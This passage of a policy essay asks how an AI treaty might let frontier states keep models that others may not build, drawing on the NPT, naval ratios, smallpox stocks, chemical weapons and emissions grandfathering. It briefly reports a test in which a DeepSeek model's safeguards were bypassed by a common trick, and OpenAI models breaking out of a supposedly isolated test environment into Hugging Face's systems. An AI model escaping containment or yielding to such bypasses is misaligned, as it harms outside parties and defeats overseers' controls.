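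The weakness of the reply became obvious in June 2026. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere. The company couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost them without warning. International access to the more widely used of the two returned on 1 July, after the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be withdrawn overnight.

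A service that can disappear for almost three weeks isn't a secure way to meet a basic need. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that dependent states negotiate guarantees of access, run models on hardware they control, and keep published models in reserve. The reply is fairly good with those arrangements, at least for needs that a weaker model can meet while the stronger one is unavailable.

If a treaty limited the total computing power for running models, Shue's distinction would apply more directly. A data centre that makes advertisements would then use computing power that a clinic could have used, and the clinic should come first.

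### Power over other countries

The June episode also raises a worry separate from need. France is rich and can feed itself, but a decision in Washington still interrupted work there. Political philosophers call this kind of relationship domination. One person dominates another if she can interfere in his life whenever she likes, even if she never does. A slave with a kind master is still dominated, so a promise to behave well doesn't remove the problem.

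The right to emit carbon gives a country influence by making it richer. Control of leading AI models may also give a state direct power over other governments, including the ability to read their communications. Woodward and Rogoyski draw on work by Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who describe how states at the centre of global networks can cut others off or watch what passes through. A state could do both with a model that other governments use in every ministry, and it could use a model that is good at hacking against countries that have never adopted it.

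Countries normally respond to this kind of dependence by building an alternative. The United States used to degrade the civilian GPS signal, and it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski note that this possibility was enough to make Europe build its own system, Galileo, even though most European governments were American allies. China and Russia invested in their own systems too, and the combined cost was tens of billions of dollars. A treaty that capped training would make it illegal to build the AI equivalent of Galileo, so the objection from power is much stronger than it would be in an ordinary market.

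Anthropic, which wants the United States to stay ahead, provides some of the best evidence for the objection. It argues that if a Chinese developer had built a model like Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government could have used it to penetrate critical American infrastructure. It also quotes a Chinese analyst who compared the American model to "a fully automatic Gatling gun" and China's tools to swords. If this danger would have justified American fears of a Chinese lead, people in countries such as India and Brazil may reasonably fear an American lead for the same reason.

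Anthropic would answer that such power is safer with democracies than with dictatorships, which could use AI to watch and repress people without human enforcers. This is a serious point about how a government treats its own citizens. But it is less reassuring to foreigners, who cannot vote in American elections, and the restrictions in June at first made no exception for allies.

It is uncertain how much power a finished model would give its owner if development stopped. Woodward and Rogoyski think AI still mainly helps attackers exploit familiar weaknesses, and does not yet get them into well-maintained systems. During a halt, defenders would have time to repair the flaws that existing models can find. Permission to keep developing models is more worrying. Anthropic expects leading models to speed up research on chips, biotechnology and new materials, so a state that could keep improving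 its models might pull ahead in all three fields.

#### Fewer holders may be safer

The main reply is that letting more countries have dangerous models would endanger everybody, including the countries that feel dominated. Suppose each holder independently has a 1 percent chance per year of causing a disaster, through an accident or misuse. The chance of at least one disaster in twenty years is then 33 percent with two holders and 98 percent with twenty.

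These figures are invented, but they show why spreading a dangerous model would be a poor remedy for domination. However, the chance would be zero if nobody had the model, so the same argument is also a reason for the two holders to give it up. To justify keeping it, they would need to add that neither could be sure the other had deleted every copy, so a state that gave up its model might be dominated by one that hadn't.

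A balance between two or three holders might also be safer than having one holder or many, though people who have studied the present rivalry disagree about this. Anthropic dislikes close races because they tempt developers to release models before testing them properly, and it would prefer a clear democratic lead. The Cairo Review warns that a state which expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage might attack the rival's data centres, and that China might move against Taiwan, where the most advanced AI chips are made. A treaty that stopped both sides would ease these worries, since neither would be about to gain a decisive lead.

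But such a balance mainly protects the United States and China from each other. Other countries benefit if they can turn to one when the other threatens them, but not if the two agree to share control, as they would under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

Neither China nor the United States has a record that would reassure outsiders. Anthropic cites American government tests in which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. In July 2026, several OpenAI models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while OpenAI was testing them in what it believed was an isolated environment.

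### What each objection would have to show

An objection can defeat a state's claim to keep a capability, reduce how much of it the state may keep or for how long, or only attach conditions to keeping it. The table lists what a latecomer would have to show to achieve each result.

| Objection | Defeats the claim if | Reduces the claim if | Only adds conditions if |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | Wrongful acts explain the whole lead, and nothing since has made the present distribution fair | Unfairly holding rivals back explains part of the lead, which shortens the time the state may keep it | The state got ahead fairly, but with help for which it still owes the helpers a share of the benefits |
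| Need | People lack something essential that only this capability can provide, and they can't get it safely while others have exclusive control | Luxury uses take up chips or tolerable risk that basic needs require | Guaranteed access or weaker models would meet the need |
| Power | The holders could coerce other states, no outside check would stop them, and giving up the capability would remove the threat | Only certain abilities, such as finding software flaws, create the threat, and the state can give those up separately | Outsiders could detect misuse and stop it |

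Latecomers can gather most of the evidence about history and need themselves. Frontier states hold most of the evidence about power, because they know what their unreleased models can do and have little reason to tell anyone. It would be unfair to reject the objection from power because latecomers cannot prove something that only frontier states can check. A frontier state that wants to keep a model should therefore have to let outsiders test it first. If it refuses, negotiators should assume that the model is dangerous to outsiders.

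## Learning from arms treaties that let some states keep what others gave up

Governments have often agreed that something dangerous should not spread and then had to decide who could keep it. They let five states keep nuclear weapons, allowed five navies unequal fleets of battleships, and left the smallpox virus with two laboratories. For chemical weapons, they instead required every state that joined the treaty to destroy its stock.

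| | Who kept what | Cut-off or ratio | Promise to the others | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Five states kept nuclear weapons | A test explosion before 1 January 1967 | Civil nuclear technology, and talks on disarmament | Much technology shared; all five still armed |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Five powers kept unequal battle fleets | 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan | No new fortifications in much of the Pacific | Held until Japan's withdrawal ended the treaty in 1936 |
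| Smallpox virus | One laboratory each in the United States and Russia | Designation by the World Health Organization (WHO) | Supervised research, then destruction | Research done; destruction repeatedly postponed |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Nobody | None | The same duties for every party | Declared stocks destroyed by 2023, eleven years late |

### Nuclear weapons and the date in Article IX

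Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China meet this definition. All other members of the treaty promise never to make or accept nuclear weapons.

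The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Governments signed the treaty in July 1968, so no country could qualify by rushing a test. China qualified because it had exploded its first bomb in October 1964, about two years before the cutoff. India exploded its first in 1974 and cannot qualify unless the parties amend the treaty, which any of the five nuclear-weapon states can block under Article VIII. South Africa built six bombs after the cutoff and had to dismantle them before it joined in 1991. This is strong grandfathering on Knight's scale, because a country's needs and conduct don't affect which group it belongs to.

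Article III also requires the states without weapons, but not the five, to accept inspections of all their peaceful nuclear activities. When the UN General Assembly voted on the treaty in 1968, four states opposed it and 21 abstained, including India and Brazil, according to the IAEA, the UN-linked agency that carries out the inspections. France also abstained, although the treaty would let it keep its bombs. France and China joined only in 1992.

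#### What the other states got in return

Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states have mostly kept this promise. Many countries without bombs run reactors, but suppliers restrict sales of uranium enrichment equipment, which can also produce material for a bomb. In 2008 the main suppliers made an exception that let India buy civil nuclear technology without joining the treaty. Members that had given up weapons to get the same access could reasonably question whether they had gained anything by doing so.

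In the 1960s engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions, so in Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty the five nuclear-weapon states promised to share the benefits with the other members, at a price that excluded research and development. Nobody received this service, because the method proved impractical and spread fallout. Article V is still an interesting precedent for AI because it offered states the benefits of a dangerous device without giving them the device.

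The most important promise is in Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, where every party undertakes to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. The article sets no deadline or target, and no body is responsible for deciding whether a state is negotiating in good faith.

The world had roughly 40,000 nuclear warheads when governments signed the treaty and about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), written for the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, estimates that about 12,187 remained in January 2026. The reduction was large, but it came mostly from deals between Washington and Moscow and the end of the Cold War, and it has nearly stopped. Kristensen and Korda attribute the continuing fall entirely to the United States and Russia dismantling warheads they had already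 retired. The number available for use rose by roughly 130 in a year, and all nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their arsenals. By SIPRI's country figures, the five states that the treaty exempts hold 11,677 of the warheads, or 96 percent.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. Its expiry left the two largest arsenals without agreed limits for the first time in over fifty years (Chatham House, *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away*, 2026).

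#### The 2026 Review Conference

The parties meet about every five years to review the treaty. At the conference that ended on 22 May 2026, they failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document. The immediate cause was a sentence declaring that Iran could never have nuclear weapons. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that American diplomats insisted on keeping that sentence, and Iran objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

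*Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference* (Wan, 2026) argues that blaming Iran hides the weakness of the draft. The five nuclear-weapon states had accused one another of secret tests and dangerous build-ups, but they cooperated to remove specific disarmament commitments from the text. The final version asked only for "constructive dialogue", which might help future talks. The United States also tried to delete a passage supporting the ban on nuclear tests, but other states kept it in.

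*A Broken Bargain?*, an article from the British security think tank BASIC, criticizes the habit of treating the promises in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as separate. The nuclear-weapon states insist that others stay unarmed while progress on their own disarmament commitments stalls. The article warns that this leaves the treaty legally in force but politically weaker.

### India's charge of nuclear apartheid

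India has made the best-known complaint about the treaty. Perkovich (1998) reports in *Think Again* that Indian officials had been calling the system "apartheid" since the late 1960s. The term became famous after India tested five nuclear devices in May 1998 and Jaswant Singh, then a senior adviser to India's prime minister, defended the tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh 1998).

Singh argued that every country's security counts equally, and asked why nuclear weapons would make India dangerous if they made the five safer. He thought the parties made matters much worse in 1995 by extending the treaty indefinitely. Its original term was 25 years, which had at least left its inequality open to review. In Singh's view, the extension made existing arsenals permanently legitimate and left India no reason to wait. He wanted either universal disarmament or equal security for every country.

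The second option would be alarming if every country took it. Singh also gave ordinary strategic reasons for the tests, including a war with China in 1962 and Chinese help for Pakistan's bomb, so it is hard to know how much the treaty's unfairness influenced India. But his complaint doesn't depend on India's motives. Tannenwald (2013), in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, found that many developing countries shared the complaint and worried mainly about whether the inequality would be permanent.

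#### Defences of the bargain

Christopher Ford, a former American non-proliferation official, argues in *Haves and Have-Nots* (2011) that governments are wrong to apologise for the unfairness of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. He reasons that nuclear weapons could destroy civilisation, so an unequal arrangement that prevents this is "a perfectly good solution". He adds that critics contradict themselves if they call the weapons both decisive and useless.

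A weapon may be useless if every country has it or none does, but still give a great advantage to the only country on a continent that has it. Ford's main argument is better, but it supports only keeping the number of nuclear states small, and any small number would do. He accepts that whether anyone should have nuclear weapons at all is a separate moral question.

Another defence is that the excluded states benefit from one another's restraint. Brazil and Argentina each protect the other by promising not to build a bomb. Both may be safer under an unequal treaty than in a world where they and thirty other states had nuclear weapons. This seems to be the best case for the NPT, because it rests on the interests of the states that gave something up. It shows that the treaty is better for them than no treaty, but not that a fairer one was impossible.

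In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans possession with no exemption for states that already have the weapons. A nuclear-armed state may join, but it must take its weapons out of service immediately and destroy them within ten years, a deadline the members set later. More than 70 states have joined, but none is nuclear-armed, so the treaty does not yet bind any state that would have to disarm.

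### Battleships and the ratio Japan rejected

The Washington Naval Treaty divided capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) among states by ratio instead of restricting them to a closed group. In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were in an expensive race to build these ships. Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap thirty American ships, built or under construction, if the others made similar cuts.

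The Washington Naval Treaty, signed in February 1922, allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The American negotiators had based the limits for the three largest navies on their existing fleets, including ships under construction, so the treaty fixed those navies' relative strength in the middle of an arms race.

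The Washington Naval Treaty named the ships to be scrapped, as a note to the draft AI treaty from *If Anyone Builds It* mentions. Negotiators argued for weeks over the Japanese battleship *Mutsu*. The Americans counted it as unfinished, which would have meant scrapping it, but Japan, whose schoolchildren had helped pay for the ship, insisted it was complete. Japan kept the *Mutsu*, and in exchange the United States finished two battleships it had offered to scrap and Britain built two new ones.

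Japan had wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage, the least its naval planners thought they needed to defeat a fleet crossing the Pacific, but it got 60 percent. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams and knew that Japan would settle for this. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific territories, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong, and they kept this promise while the treaty lasted. Japan accepted a similar restriction on many of its own islands. Without stronger bases nearby, an American fleet would have struggled to fight in Japanese waters, so the concession directly addressed what Japan feared.

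The 5:3 ratio was less clearly unfair to Japan than it looks. The American economy was several times larger than Japan's, and Japan's chief delegate, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, accepted the terms partly because he knew that Japan could not win an unrestricted race. The ratio may have been more favourable than any Japan could have achieved by building more ships. Many Japanese naval officers still saw it as a judgement on their country's rank.

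The limits on capital ships held, but competition moved to cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, limited cruiser fleets too. In 1934 Japan demanded an equal ceiling for all the major navies, didn't get it, and gave notice that December that it would leave the first treaty. Under that treaty's terms, one party's withdrawal ended it for everyone, so it lapsed at the end of 1936. By the time Japan gave notice, it had seized Manchuria, and its leaders wanted a larger fleet for reasons that had little to do with fairness. A more generous ratio might have delayed the break but probably would not have prevented it.

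### The virus that nobody has destroyed

Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and in 1980 the World Health Assembly, which governs the WHO, declared the disease eradicated. Many laboratories still had samples of the virus, and the WHO asked them to destroy these or send them to one of two authorised collections, in Atlanta and Moscow. By 1984 every other laboratory known to have the virus had complied. The Russian collection later moved to Vector, a research centre in Siberia.

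The two hosts were the Cold War superpowers, but they had to accept conditions that the nuclear-weapon states do not face. The WHO inspects both laboratories, and an international committee reviews their proposed experiments. Other laboratories may not hold more than a fifth of the virus's genome. These rules are WHO recommendations without the legal force of a treaty, but the two states have generally followed them.

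The United States and Russia have not destroyed their collections of smallpox virus. WHO experts recommended destroying both by the end of 1993. The World Health Assembly later set a date of June 1999, then let the laboratories keep the virus until 2002 at the latest. In 2002 it extended this for approved research without setting a new deadline. When the United States and Russia asked for five more years in 2011, Iran and other states objected, and the Assembly postponed the question to 2014, when it again failed to agree.

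Some of the reasons for delay were legitimate. A Soviet defector had revealed that his country made smallpox into a weapon, and nobody could be sure that no hidden stocks remained. Researchers used the live virus to develop antiviral drugs, and American regulators approved the first one in 2018. But research on drugs, vaccines and better tests has no natural end, because there is always another improvement to make, and the people best placed to judge whether it is finished tend to be the people doing it.

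Destroying the two official smallpox collections would achieve less today than in 1993, because it would no longer guarantee that nobody could have the virus. In 2014, workers clearing a storage room near Washington found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s, some still containing live virus. In 2017, it emerged that Canadian scientists had assembled horsepox, a related virus, from DNA they had ordered by mail. The smallpox genome is public, so a skilled laboratory might be able to recreate smallpox too.

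### Why everyone gave up chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids all parties, even those that already had chemical weapons, to make, keep or use them. It took effect in 1997 and gave owners ten years to destroy their stocks, with a possible five-year extension. Eight states declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes, most of it Russian and American. Russia finished destroying its stocks in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Both missed the final 2012 deadline by years, but inspectors could track the destruction, and the treaty survived the delay.

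The United States at first sought an exception to this equality. In 1989 President George H. W. Bush proposed that it destroy 98 percent of its chemical weapons but keep the rest until every country capable of making them had joined the treaty. Other states objected that this would create another privileged group like the one in the NPT. In May 1991 Bush dropped the condition and promised to destroy everything.

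For the states that owned them, chemical weapons had become more of a burden than an asset by the time they gave them up. The weapons had terrified soldiers in the First World War, but troops with masks and protective suits can fight through an attack, and a change in the wind can blow the gas back onto the side that released it. The United States and the Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons as a stronger deterrent. Much of the American stock was old and some of it was leaking, and in 1985, long before the Chemical Weapons Convention existed, Congress had ordered the army to destroy most of it.

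The Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose, so states that gave up chemical weapons kept the peaceful uses of chemistry. A factory may make a substance for pesticides or medicines that it could not make for shells. Each party may hold up to one tonne of the most dangerous agents for research, medicine and protection, whether it once had thousands of tonnes or none. The chemical industry supported the treaty and accepted inspections.

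India's behaviour suggests that the equal rule mattered as well. In the article attacking the NPT, Singh noted with approval that India was an original party to the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the convention, India declared a stockpile it had previously denied having and destroyed it by 2009. The equal rule doesn't fully explain this, since India also had less use for nerve gas than for a nuclear bomb. Egypt never joined the convention despite its equal rule, partly because the NPT barred Egypt from having nuclear weapons while Israel had them and remained outside that treaty.

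Destroying declared stocks didn't end chemical warfare. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, declared a stock, and later used sarin and chlorine. In 2018 attackers used a Soviet-designed nerve agent against a former Russian spy in England.

### Which precedents fit AI

People who write about AI treaties often cite these examples. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the nuclear and chemical treaties the strongest precedents for enforceable commitments with inspections. They are good precedents for inspection, but they have opposite rules on who may keep weapons, so anyone who cites both still has to choose which rule an AI treaty should follow.

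The nuclear comparison works best for chips. A bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which only large and expensive plants can produce. Advanced AI chips are similarly scarce, and few factories can make them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", a non-proliferation treaty for the most advanced chips. Negotiators could also divide chips by ratio, as they did battleships. But even the Washington ratio of 5:3 angered Japan, and America's present lead over China in computing power is something like sixteen to one.

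The limit on battleships encouraged states to build cruisers, and a limit on chips might likewise push competition into better data and algorithms. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) expects such advances to keep improving models under a compute cap.

Trained models are much more like the smallpox virus. Owners can hide copies, and someone with the right knowledge and equipment can produce an equivalent. That knowledge spreads quickly. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), open-source developers might be only several months behind even if the leading groups stopped publishing and leaking their methods. Only four states outside the original five have nuclear weapons today, almost six decades after the NPT. It would be rash to expect an AI exemption to stay exclusive for nearly as long unless the treaty also controlled chips and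 research.

Civilian value is an even larger difference between AI models and nuclear weapons. Germany can generate electricity without owning a warhead, so the NPT could deny most states nuclear weapons while promising them help with nuclear power. A general-purpose AI model that finds flaws in software can also teach children and write business reports, so a treaty that denied states the model would also deny them most of its benefits. Frontier states could instead offer access to their models, much as Article V of the NPT offered the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, such as digging canals. This might work better than the Article V offer because models are already useful, but it would leave other states dependent on the models' owners.

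Commercial value also makes owners less willing to give things up. Governments pay to store nerve gas and maintain warheads, while a leading model earns money for its company. Judging by the chemical treaty, owners will most readily agree that everyone should give up systems that earn little and frighten even their makers, such as a model trained specifically to design pathogens. Getting them to agree to this for a general model with millions of paying customers would be much harder. This is an inference from one success, but it fits the nuclear and smallpox cases, where the owners kept what they still considered valuable.

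States can most easily give up something that nobody has. Scher and colleagues contrast the NPT, which limits an existing threat, with their own draft, which is meant to prevent superintelligence from ever existing. The contrast is correct for superintelligence, but their draft also lets owners keep today's models, which makes it more like the NPT than they suggest.

The nuclear bargain also depended on a political condition that AI may lack. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of such comparisons, reports Boudreaux's argument that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in stopping other states from getting nuclear weapons. The review also warns that a "club" of advanced states could deepen global inequality. A common fear might bring the United States and China to an agreement, but it would give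 them no obvious reason to be generous to other states.

### Lasting is different from fair

Supporters of an exemption can point out that the NPT has lasted. It has about 190 parties, and NTI's *Risky Business* credits the treaty and the institutions around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. Chatham House also considers the treaty's record on proliferation impressive, even after the failure of 2026. This is fairly good evidence that an unequal treaty can work, though nobody knows how many countries would have built bombs without it. Many were too poor to build them, and others relied on American protection.

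The survival of an unequal treaty is weak evidence that it is fair. A state may stay in a treaty it thinks unjust because leaving would bring sanctions, or because its neighbours might leave too. The smallpox arrangement has lasted for four decades, but few governments want the virus, so most give up little by accepting it. The Washington treaty lasted less than fifteen years. Japan had the shipyards to build the warships the treaty denied it and, by the 1930s, leaders who wanted to build them. These cases suggest that an unequal treaty survives as long as the excluded states lack either the means or a strong wish to catch up. Resentment can strengthen that wish, but the treaty may last a long time even if the resentment is justified.

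Tannenwald defines fairness as a lack of bias in treatment, so that states in similar positions get similar rules. China and India were both large, poor countries with serious security fears, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty treats them differently because China tested a bomb ten years before India. In 1968, the only relevant difference between them was that China already had the weapon. Persuading a state to disarm is harder than persuading it not to start, which could justify treating the two differently while disarmament was under way. That justification depends on Article VI's commitment to negotiate disarmament, and each decade without serious negotiations makes the difference in treatment harder to defend.

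Ford avoids this problem by arguing that preventing catastrophe matters more than fairness, without claiming that the treaty is fair. A frontier state could say the same about AI, and it might be right. But it would be asking latecomers to accept an unfair rule for the sake of safety, and it could not also claim to be entitled to its models.

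## Choosing a cut-off date and an end to the advantage

Suppose a frontier state drops every claim of entitlement, and latecomers still agree, for the sake of safety, to let it keep its models for a while. The drafters then need a cut-off date, which separates what states may keep from what they may not acquire, and a later date when the exemption ends. Governments and companies can often anticipate both dates, so a badly chosen one can do harm before the treaty exists.

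### Before, during or after the negotiations

Say two governments announce in January that they are negotiating a limit, sign it in December and bring it into force the following June.

A cut-off date that has already passed cannot start a race to qualify, because it is too late to build anything that would. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty used such a date, 1 January 1967, eighteen months before it opened for signature. AI changes so fast that the same gap could exclude most of the models in use when a treaty was signed. The Kyoto Protocol measured most countries' emissions against 1990 levels, seven years before its adoption. For an AI treaty adopted in 2026, a seven-year gap would put the cut-off in 2019, before GPT-3 was released.

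An early date also determines who is exempt. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, so a date set just after American developers cross a threshold would exempt only the United States. China would insist on a later date. By then American developers would have advanced further, and the two governments would have the same argument about a higher threshold.

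A cut-off in June gives hospitals and other users the most warning. It also gives every developer six months after signature to finish as much as possible, and a state that can only just reach the threshold by then has a strong incentive to do so. A late date also puts states that showed restraint at a disadvantage. IETA (2023), an industry association for emissions trading, points out that free permits based on past emissions can penalise companies that cut emissions early, because lower past emissions earn them fewer permits. Similarly, a government that slowed its AI developers before the treaty would have less to keep.

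The day of the announcement is probably the best compromise. Finance ministers who raise the tax on cigarettes often do it the same evening, because smokers would stock up if they had a month's notice. Two leading states could likewise declare that nothing trained after the day of the announcement will qualify for an exemption. Developers who expected the talks to fail would carry on, but they would be building for the ordinary market, with no hope of winning a protected position. One weakness of this approach is that rumours could prompt companies to hurry before the announcement. An attentive company could already have taken Trump's remark about "joint guardrails" in November 2026 as a reason to do so, though the remark was so vague that few would have changed their plans.

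A treaty could set different cut-off dates for different claims. Knight treats habits that people acquired before the 1990s as largely involuntary, because few understood climate change until then. Finke mentions that many leading figures in AI, both Chinese and American, have signed a 2023 statement comparing the risk from AI to that of nuclear war. A developer whose head signed it has a weaker claim than a hospital that later bought one of its models, so the date for compensating developers could be earlier than the date for protecting patients.

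#### Unfinished projects and proof of age

The drafters also have to decide what counts as existing on the chosen day. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, based its limits on production in 1986. It let some countries add the output of factories already under construction or contract, provided the factories were finished by the end of 1990. Negotiators wrote this clause largely for the Soviet Union, whose five-year plan included new plants.

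A similar clause would be tolerable for half-built data centres, which inspectors can count, but a bad idea for training runs, because it would let a developer finish a model that did not exist on the cut-off date.

Models are also easy to backdate because a file of weights, unlike a building site that a satellite can photograph, carries no reliable sign of its age. To guard against this, developers could deposit a digital fingerprint of each file on the cut-off date. This is a short code computed from the file, which reveals nothing useful about the model but changes completely if anyone alters a single number. Inspectors could then treat any model without a deposited fingerprint as new. Owners would have to register each later repair, which would also make it harder to pass off an upgrade as maintenance.

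### Why one year makes a poor baseline

If states share out a total, they need a baseline as well as a cut-off date. The baseline is the measured level of past use from which they calculate entitlements. Knight objects to using a single year, because a baseline of the past year fully counts what happened 364 days ago and ignores what happened 365 days ago, though there is no moral difference between the two. A cold country that had a mild winter in the base year would also receive too few permits for the normal winters that followed.

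Lifetime totals don't solve the problem, because a population with an average age of 50 may have emitted more in total than one with an average age of 40, even if it emits less each year. Knight therefore proposes average emissions per year of life. This measure is hard to apply to AI, since almost everybody began using powerful models within the last few years, but the idea that the period should represent what people normally depend on still applies. If transition costs justify the exemption, drafters should measure how much hospitals and offices used a model over a typical year or two, which may have little to do with how many chips its owner had.

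The Kyoto Protocol shows how much the choice of year can matter. Its targets, which ranged from 92 percent of 1990 emissions for most rich countries to 110 percent for Iceland, got most of the attention, but the baseline was sometimes more valuable. Russia's target was 100 percent. Because its economy had collapsed after 1990, its emissions were already about a third lower when governments adopted the protocol, so it had a large surplus to sell without acting to cut emissions. Australia obtained a clause that let it count emissions from clearing land in its 1990 baseline. Land clearing had fallen sharply since then, so the country's target of 108 percent was even easier to meet than it looked.

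A state that proposes a base year for AI will know what its developers were doing that year, so negotiators should work out everybody's share under several possible years before they discuss percentages.

### Baselines that move

Some schemes update the baseline instead of fixing a base year, so each new round of permits depends on the most recent figures. This keeps the data current, but anyone who uses less now will receive fewer permits later.

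*On the Design of Optimal Grandfathering Schemes for Emission Allowances* (Lange and Böhringer, 2003) studies this effect in a two-period model. The result depends on whether the trading system is open or closed.

In a small open system, firms trade permits at a price they cannot influence. Suppose a permit costs €20, and each tonne a firm emits this year earns it free permits worth €5 next year. The firm will then refuse to make a cut that costs €18, because emitting the tonne costs it only €15 net. This is wasteful, since the permit it would have saved is worth €20 to someone else. Lange and Böhringer conclude that the best scheme for an open system must not link a firm's later permits to its own earlier decisions at all.

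In a closed system, the total is fixed and the price adjusts. Every firm has the same incentive to emit more, but they can't all do so, and their bidding drives up the price. If it rises to €25, each firm again makes every cut that costs less than €20, and the cheapest cuts still happen. Lange and Böhringer therefore find that a closed system can safely hand out permits in proportion to first-period emissions, plus an amount that no firm can influence. Their model has a fixed number of firms, but *Emissions trading with updated grandfathering*, a later discussion paper, let firms enter and leave the market and found that updating worked surprisingly like a fixed baseline.

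Neither work is about AI, but the distinction is useful for it. Once a treaty has capped the world's total training compute, updating the baseline might do little damage. Before the cap takes effect, the total isn't fixed, so a state that builds more chips to raise its baseline adds to the world's stock. Racing therefore does the most damage before the limit, when no treaty yet exists to prevent it. The theorem also concerns only efficiency, so a scheme could meet its conditions and still reward past use forever.

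When the European Commission prepared the second phase of the EU's emissions trading scheme, for 2008 to 2012, it indicated that the distribution of permits should depend on what firms had done before trading began in 2005. That way, firms could not get more permits by increasing their emissions later.

### A race for refrigerant quotas

The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extended the Montreal Protocol to HFCs, refrigerants that are powerful greenhouse gases. It gave rich and poor countries different baselines, which allows a rough comparison of past and future dates.

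For developed countries, the baseline came mainly from their use of HFCs in 2011 to 2013, years that were already over when governments agreed on the text. For China and most other developing countries, the baseline years were 2020 to 2022, still more than three years away. China Chemical Reporter's *A transformation from the second generation to the third generation* (2020) reports that Chinese manufacturers remembered prices rising when quotas restricted the previous generation of refrigerants, and that some built HFC plants faster to be ready for the baseline period and compete for larger quotas. The article lists capacity increases for three refrigerants totalling 170,000 tonnes a year. Demand for air conditioning may explain some of this, but the trade press openly described the quota as a motive.

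There was good reason for the later baseline. Developing countries had used few HFCs in 2011, and an early date would have held them to that level. The whole Montreal Protocol reflects the same concern. Developed countries had to stop using most CFCs, the main ozone-damaging chemicals, by 1996, while developing countries had until 2010 and received money from a common fund. Under the Kigali Amendment, developed countries had to make their first cut in HFCs, of 10 percent, in 2019 and must reach a cut of 85 percent by 2036. China had to stop increasing its use in 2024 and must cut it by 10 percent by 2029. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *China's emissions of climate-harming refrigerants* criticizes the Chinese cap for leaving room for growth.

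This is nearly the opposite of grandfathering, since the countries that had used the most had to stop first. It suited the ozone problem because substitutes existed and a few more years of use in poor countries were tolerable. Latecomers could ask for the same extra time under an AI limit if the danger grew slowly with total use. If one more powerful model might cause a disaster, giving them ten more years to build one would be unsafe, but they could still ask frontier states to give up their own models first.

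### Free permits that became profits

The EU emissions trading scheme shows that companies can profit from an exemption they receive for free. Governments gave away at least 90% of the permits in the first two phases, but electricity companies raised their prices as if they had bought them.

A company that burns coal to produce a unit of electricity uses up a permit that it could have sold for, say, €20, so it won't produce the electricity unless customers pay €20 more, whether or not the permit was free. Customers paid the higher price, and the companies kept the extra money, which came to billions of euros. From 2013, most electricity companies had to buy their permits at auction.

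Manufacturers kept receiving free permits. I4CE, a French institute for climate economics, calculated from the plans for 2021 to 2030 that industry would get 40.4 percent of the cap free, or 6.3 billion permits. By then officials were allocating free permits by multiplying a factory's activity by a benchmark for emissions per unit of output, so a dirty factory no longer received extra permits for being dirty. They also planned to tighten the benchmark by 1 percent a year. IETA calls allocation by past emissions a transitional approach, and the EU did move away from it. But although the transition began in 2005, the EU still planned to give industry free permits in 2030.

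The owner of an exempt AI model would also charge whatever customers would pay, however little the exemption cost. Drafters can learn from the benchmark and make any exemption that has to continue depend on how securely an owner runs a model instead of how much the owner ran in the past.

### Moving from past shares to other shares

Few people would defend a permanent division by past use, but an immediate switch to another rule can be very disruptive. Convergence is a scheduled move from past use to the new rule. The best-known version in climate policy is the Global Commons Institute's plan, Contraction and Convergence. Under it, total world emissions shrink while national shares move steadily towards an equal amount per person by an agreed date. Knight counts this as moderate grandfathering, because heavy emitters start with larger shares and lose the excess gradually. Bovens favours a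 gradual move of this sort.

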